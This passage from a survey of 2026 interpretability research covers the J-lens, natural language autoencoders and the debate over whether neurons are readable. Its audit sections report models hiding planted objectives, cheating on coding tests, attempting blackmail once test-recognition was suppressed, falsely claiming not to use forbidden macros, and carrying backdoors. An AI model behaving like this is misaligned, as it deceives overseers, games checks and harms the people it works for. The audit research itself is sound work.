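Nanda reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. He was convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He was less sure about the details of how J-space is organised, and whether they hold for other models. He and his colleagues replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They also found preliminary evidence that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" become active on ambiguous sentences.

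He expects the J-lens to help auditors think of explanations for strange behaviour, but also to give many false positives and miss important things. He notes that it shows which variables a model has stored, but not how the model computed them. With Deep Blue, this would be like seeing that the machine had detected a pinned knight, but not the circuit that detected it or the value added to the score.

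The paper's title refers to a theory from neuroscience, in which specialised parts of the brain share a small amount of information through a common workspace. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, agree in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that J-space has many of the same functions. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown information entering J-space all at once, as the theory requires. Anthropic then gave Claude inputs that blended two countries. In early layers the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model they switched sharply from one country to the other.

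Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. A further experiment with lists of unrelated words found only about six present at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have conscious experience, and The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* calls J-space an unfalsifiable way to track it.

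### Turning an activation into a paragraph

Two months earlier, Anthropic had published a method that produces whole paragraphs instead of single tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. One, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

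L = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This design resembles an SAE, but it represents each activation as a paragraph instead of a list of feature strengths. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to good reconstructions. Both models first train on summaries of the text that produced each activation, because without this step the verbalizer writes nonsense. The finished systems accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

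Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help to rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. A false detail can help if it concerns the right subject. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Across many texts, the descriptions contained false claims at a substantial rate, and further training didn't reduce it.

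Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true than isolated ones. Removing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. To test whether the two models had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

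Researchers can make these checks because they have the text the model was reading. They have no such record of what the model inferred or intended, so a fluent sentence about its plans could be made up, and nobody could catch this by rereading the prompt. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* also objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description.

Researchers can partly check these descriptions by editing them and seeing whether the model's output changes. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "grab it", the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" throughout the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house", though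 the edit sometimes produced odd endings. This suggests the original description had captured something that influenced the next line.

### Audits with a planted objective

A better test of these methods is to use them on a model whose hidden objective the test's designers already know. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit supposed faults in the reward models that score its answers during training. For example, the model had learned that reward models favour recipes with chocolate in them, so it added chocolate to recipes. It also concealed its objective from users. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

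Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to this model at the start of its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a model trained without the objective, nor in the misaligned model when the researchers used the logit lens instead. But the researchers knew which words to count because they knew the objective. A team that didn't know it would have had to pick those words out from more ordinary entries such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

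Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to repeating the original game by giving the same model to an automated auditing agent, a language model that runs its own investigation. Agents that could read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder found the root cause of the behaviour more effectively than agents with other tools. They could succeed without seeing the training data that had caused it, which earlier automated auditors had not managed. Invented details in the descriptions matter less here, because the agent can treat a description as a lead and test it against the model's behaviour.

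In a second example of a planted fault, other researchers had trained a model on documents about cheating in coding tests, and then on coding tasks where it learned to cheat. On ordinary coding requests, the J-lens listed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's answers, while a normal model's lists contained almost none. These words already appeared after training on the documents, before the model had learned to cheat on the tasks. They are good evidence that something unusual had happened in training, but weaker evidence that the model intended to deceive anyone on a particular request.

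Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones. Training a model on one narrow objective can make that objective prominent in its activations in every situation, whereas an accidental fault might appear in only a few.

### Does the model recognise the test?

Audits can mislead if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 trials, but as it read the emails, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "blackmail" along with "fake" and "fictional".

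Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words. The share of trials in which Claude's written reasoning called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 trials. In most of the others, it still refused on ethical grounds. The result suggests that recognising the test was one reason for Claude's good behaviour. The experiment doesn't fully isolate that reason, because removing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write the word, and what a model writes affects what it does next.

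Natural language autoencoders have given similar signs. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, their descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being tested in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, but in under 1% of conversations with real users. Nobody can directly check what Claude had inferred in those cases, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how realistic the tests were. The descriptions mentioned a test less often when the material looked more realistic. This supports using the method to compare tests, but a single description is weaker evidence of what Claude inferred.

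### What internal readings changed in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic also used these descriptions to examine its own models before releasing them. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The idea that the user's first language was Russian kept appearing in descriptions of its activations, even before the prompt had given any plausible hint of it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

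In this case the description led to evidence that anyone could check. A finding in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, is harder to confirm. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros (small programs that automate steps). It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about how to mislead the grader, though it wrote nothing about doing so.

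Another case from the Opus 4.6 audit affected how Anthropic judged the model's intentions. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the finding that the model had calculated 491 in advance, and showed that this answer had outweighed the tool's result.

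In a similar case, the J-lens gave a more alarming reading, "hiding", as the model called the tool and before the wrong result came back. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which described tool calls as private. An auditor who saw only that word could easily have mistaken it for a sign of bad intent.

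## October–November 2026: the dispute over whether neurons are readable after all

SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition are all based on the belief that a network's own neurons are too muddled to study directly. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that belief, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing against it. Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in image and language models have jobs a person can describe, so researchers can study a network without first training a second one to untangle it.

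One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Others thought it changed little. Part of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that people can describe a neuron, that they can follow a circuit of neurons, and that they can understand a whole model. Describing neurons is the easiest, and being able to do it doesn't guarantee the other two.

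Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and stands to gain if customers believe that models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These commercial interests make tests by outsiders more valuable, though they don't make the results wrong.

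### A V shape instead of cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report in the Chinese technology press, describes how his team reached this conclusion. Gradient ascent generates a picture to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and ImageNet contains so many animals that whiskers and fur can get into the picture even if the neuron doesn't depend on them. The team adjusted the procedure to follow more closely how real photographs excite the neuron.

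They also looked for pictures that gave the neuron the most negative totals. Foxes' faces, flames, pointed car fronts and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat raised the total, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered it. InceptionV1 turns negative totals into zero, so later layers can't use this neuron to tell a ball from anything else that gives it a negative total. Researchers can still use the low end, because a label that explains both ends is less likely to fit by coincidence than one that explains only the highest totals.

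"V shape" is a broad label, though, and many photographs have a V somewhere. The label needs a test with drawn shapes, like the one Cammarata and his colleagues ran on the curve detectors.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car detector's output went to several neurons that seemed to respond to dogs. He and Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the car signal in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. If so, some later neuron should read that particular combination, but Cammarata says none does. According to Leiphone, his team used AI agents to trace the circuit and removed connections. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera and pass this information to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

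This considerably weakens the original case for superposition, because Cammarata says it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. It doesn't show that superposition is absent from other networks.

### Retraining InceptionV1

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to ordinary design faults that kept the later layers from learning well. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding improvements that later designers had introduced for other reasons, and reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

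The result shows that neither the size of the network nor the photographs forced neurons to combine unrelated things. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in small networks covered broader categories, rather than combining unrelated things as they should if small networks save space by superposition. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, for example, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

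Leiphone describes a more extreme test in which he cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, combining the work of ten detectors for curves at different angles. But this is a weak test of superposition. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features overlapped only when they were rare, and early layers detect features like edges and curves, which appear in almost every photograph. The small versions of the whole network are better evidence because they include later layers, where features are rarer.

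### How one neuron comes to mean several things

Some neurons do respond to several things, and Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something related to it, and then something related to that. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think the combination was arbitrary.

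People can connect almost any two things if they allow enough steps, so this kind of explanation could fit any neuron. Cammarata's evidence is better than an explanation made up afterwards because he watched neurons develop during training, where each step has to appear in the right order. He also retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and followed the least readable neurons he could find. They also began to detect things similar to what they already detected.

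Even when researchers know how a neuron came to have several meanings, those meanings still make its weights harder to read. Related meanings cause less difficulty because a later neuron may treat them alike, but someone still has to check whether a connection from the "iy" neuron is useful for spelling, home repairs or both.

### What "90% of neuron poles" means

Cammarata's main estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. He estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

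A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. AlexNet's neurons never output a negative number, but those in many current language models can. Such a neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream x and multiplies them, after passing one through a function called SiLU:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). SiLU barely changes a large positive number and turns a large negative one into almost zero, so the first sum works as a gate. The neuron then adds a × w to the stream, where w is a fixed list of numbers that belongs to that neuron.

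Suppose the first sum is 3 and the second is 2. SiLU gives 2.86, so a is about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times w. If the second sum is −2 instead, the neuron adds −5.7 times w, which pushes the stream in the opposite direction. If the first sum is −6 and the second is 2, the gate is almost closed and a is only about −0.03.

A neuron that promotes words about cooking at its positive pole and words about tennis at its negative pole would count as having two clean poles, although many people would say it has two unrelated meanings. The 90% figure would be higher if it counted only strong activations, and lower if it required each neuron to have a single meaning across both poles.

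Cammarata acknowledges that the number of jobs a neuron appears to have depends on the activation threshold. For example, Qwen's *Titanic* neuron activates strongly for the ship and more weakly for sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the time. A cut-off at half the maximum activation might leave one job, while a cut-off at a tenth might leave several related ones. For strong activations alone, in small samples that he examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. Results also depend on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing.

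The audit tools make mistakes in the other direction too. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The tool missed this pattern because it had looked only at the text before each activation.

These figures are far higher than those from 2023. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0. In October 2023, Anthropic publicly stated in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that individual neurons don't have consistent relationships to a network's behaviour. But the studies used different models and standards. For instance, Bricken and colleagues' rater also had to make sense of weak activations. The rise from 0 to 90% therefore reflects better tools, newer models and a more lenient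 definition of interpretability, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

### Testing descriptions that AI agents write

Goodfire published more detailed tests on 10 November, in a paper co-written by Cammarata. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons in each MLP layer into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. A dense model runs all its neurons on every token.

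First, at each token, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, for example, this would typically make the right token about 6% less probable. The result means that a neuron matters mainly when it is strongly active, not that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because they chose the 320 separately for each token. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd.

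This supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations, since the weak ones that don't fit a simple label usually have little effect on the model. It doesn't by itself show that the strong ones are interpretable.

Tigges and colleagues studied what the strong activations do by tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and how it affects later neurons. They then grouped activations that work in the same way into modes. One neuron mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all the neuron's effect. This standard differs from asking whether all the texts that activate a neuron look alike, because two texts that seem unrelated can belong to one mode if the neuron works the same way in both.

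AI agents wrote the descriptions by experimenting on the neurons. Automated describers had usually seen a list of examples once and answered in a single pass, a method that Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, also found inadequate for neurons with several meanings. They too used several agents, although they regard such neurons as widespread. Tigges and colleagues gave each finished description to another language model, which had to use it in three ways:

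| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulate the neuron's activation at each token | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write a text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

Random text makes the prediction test fairly easy. Very few random passages mention Colorado, so even the vague description "American states" would usually pick out the right passage. Passages about Utah would be a harder test because they would show whether the description is precise. Passages that activate the neuron only weakly would be harder still.

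The simulation is more demanding, because the judge has to give the right strength at the right token. The researchers removed a neuron, put the simulated activations in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss on certain texts by 0.10, and the test could repair at most 0.08 of that increase. A simulation at the reported 73% would repair about 0.06. The 73% applies only to strong activations and to the part of the damage that the test could repair.

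The test also simulates only one neuron at a time, so the rest of the model stays exact. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, had replaced most of their addition network's neurons at once with little harm. If researchers replaced thousands of Qwen's neurons with simulations of this quality, the errors might cancel or build up, and testing single neurons can't show which.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

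On 23 November, a paper written as part of a fellowship at Anthropic, the company that had done the most to popularise SAEs, supported the view that neurons are readable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used the J-lens to translate what neurons add to the residual stream into words. Most earlier descriptions covered only what activates a neuron.

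One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" to the stream in both cases, though it would seem to have two unrelated meanings if judged only by its inputs. An earlier automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention the name. The neuron's gate opens only for negative activations, so "John" belongs to its negative pole.

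Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This finding covers only what a neuron adds. At one pole, a neuron always adds a multiple of the same list of numbers, so they tested whether that list promotes one concept or several. The John neuron's list promotes one, but knowing that the neuron adds "John" isn't enough to predict which texts will activate it. Goodfire's prediction test checks that separately. The J-lens could also miss a concept that has no token of its own.

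They then moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This matters for reading long computations, because researchers had thought each layer might use a different code.

Facts were more spread out than that, and the researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Nobody can therefore expect to make a model forget the capital of France by deleting a single neuron. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still read how the model recalls it.

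### Detection, steering and audits

In a second post the same day, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most strongly, and their J-lens readings. Neither method required training a dictionary or labeling examples.

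The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had also done worse than ordinary probes, so a trained classifier is still the better choice for anyone who already has good labels. Neurons did better at steering, changing a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

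For audits, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original. They used models with planted faults, including backdoors (behaviour that appears only with a certain trigger) and emergent misalignment (wider bad behaviour caused by training on one narrow kind). The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The further training mostly reused functions that neurons already had, which helps explain why labels from the original model remain useful. The method requires both versions of the model, and a fault present from the start would appear in both.

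They also examined models that others had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, using mechanisms like backdoors. A developer who checked only a model's answers could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

### From neurons to circuits

Researchers had begun to trace circuits of neurons before Cammarata's essay. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as circuits made of SAE features, though researchers had often assumed they would need far more neurons than features. They used slopes to trace circuits directly through neurons, which avoids the reconstruction errors that make up much of some attribution graphs. Tigges and colleagues' modes depend on the same kind of tracing, and Tigges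 and colleagues followed two circuits to see how the model separates a neuron's different meanings.

Such work shows that people can follow some circuits through neurons. It doesn't yet give a way to read every connection from the weights, even if each neuron has a clear function, because the neurons all write to the same residual stream. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 neurons share a stream with 768 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap and interfere.

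In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) uses this distinction to defend the view that neurons are readable. Linsefors expects a typical well-trained transformer near full capacity to have superposition in its stream but not among its neurons, because saving space matters much more in the stream. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also points to Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, which found fewer working pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If neurons shared many extra functions, one would expect more pieces. The arguments concern what training is likely to produce and rest partly on toy models, but they fit the findings from Goodfire and Anthropic better than superposition among neurons does.

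Overlap in the stream is still a serious problem for circuit analysis. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call a connection interference if it results from the overlap and is useless or harmful to the model. Two parts that are never active together can still have a strong connection in the weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had found many connections between features that went unused across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues also take the older view that neurons are polysemantic, but even if each neuron had a single, perfectly labelled meaning, someone reading the weights between two of them could mistake interference for a step in the computation.

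Descriptions of neurons, however good, also leave out the attention heads, which are part of any circuit that moves information between words.

### More neurons per token in larger models

All of Tigges and colleagues' figures for weak activations come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

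In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
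| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number matters more than the share for explaining a model's answer, because a person can't read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, though AI agents might sort through them. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 235 features per token, but it reproduced the model only roughly.

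Goodfire's figure also depends on whether the count includes the Qwen model's shared expert, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that under Goodfire's rule the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons with the shared expert included, compared with 7.8% without it. When the researchers ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

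Mixture-of-experts models can also make neurons look more selective than they are. The router sends each expert only certain kinds of token, so the expert's neurons have less variety to respond to. In two such models, the researchers replaced the router's sorting with an ordinary program that groups similar items, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They had not run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. This work does not test whether neurons have one main job. The same team plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure.

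### How much of a whole model?

*Media Monitor* also reports an objection from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because describing a neuron means identifying what one part responds to or adds, while understanding a model means knowing how its parts work together to produce its behaviour. There is no agreed unit for measuring this understanding, so 0.01% is best read as "almost nothing".

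Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. That fairly described much of the evidence on language models in October, but less so after the November studies, which tested descriptions by removing neurons, simulating them and moving their outputs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. His judgement fits the evidence on whole models, where no study has shown that labelled neurons together explain what a model will do. Cammarata himself says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

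The texts used to test explanations may matter as much as the parts of the network being explained. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that researchers most need explanations where a model behaves in new and unexpected ways, and that success on familiar text is little evidence of success there. The post proposes testing neuron descriptions on patterns the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, instructions developers train models to follow, and prompts designed to get around safeguards. It also suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt alone.
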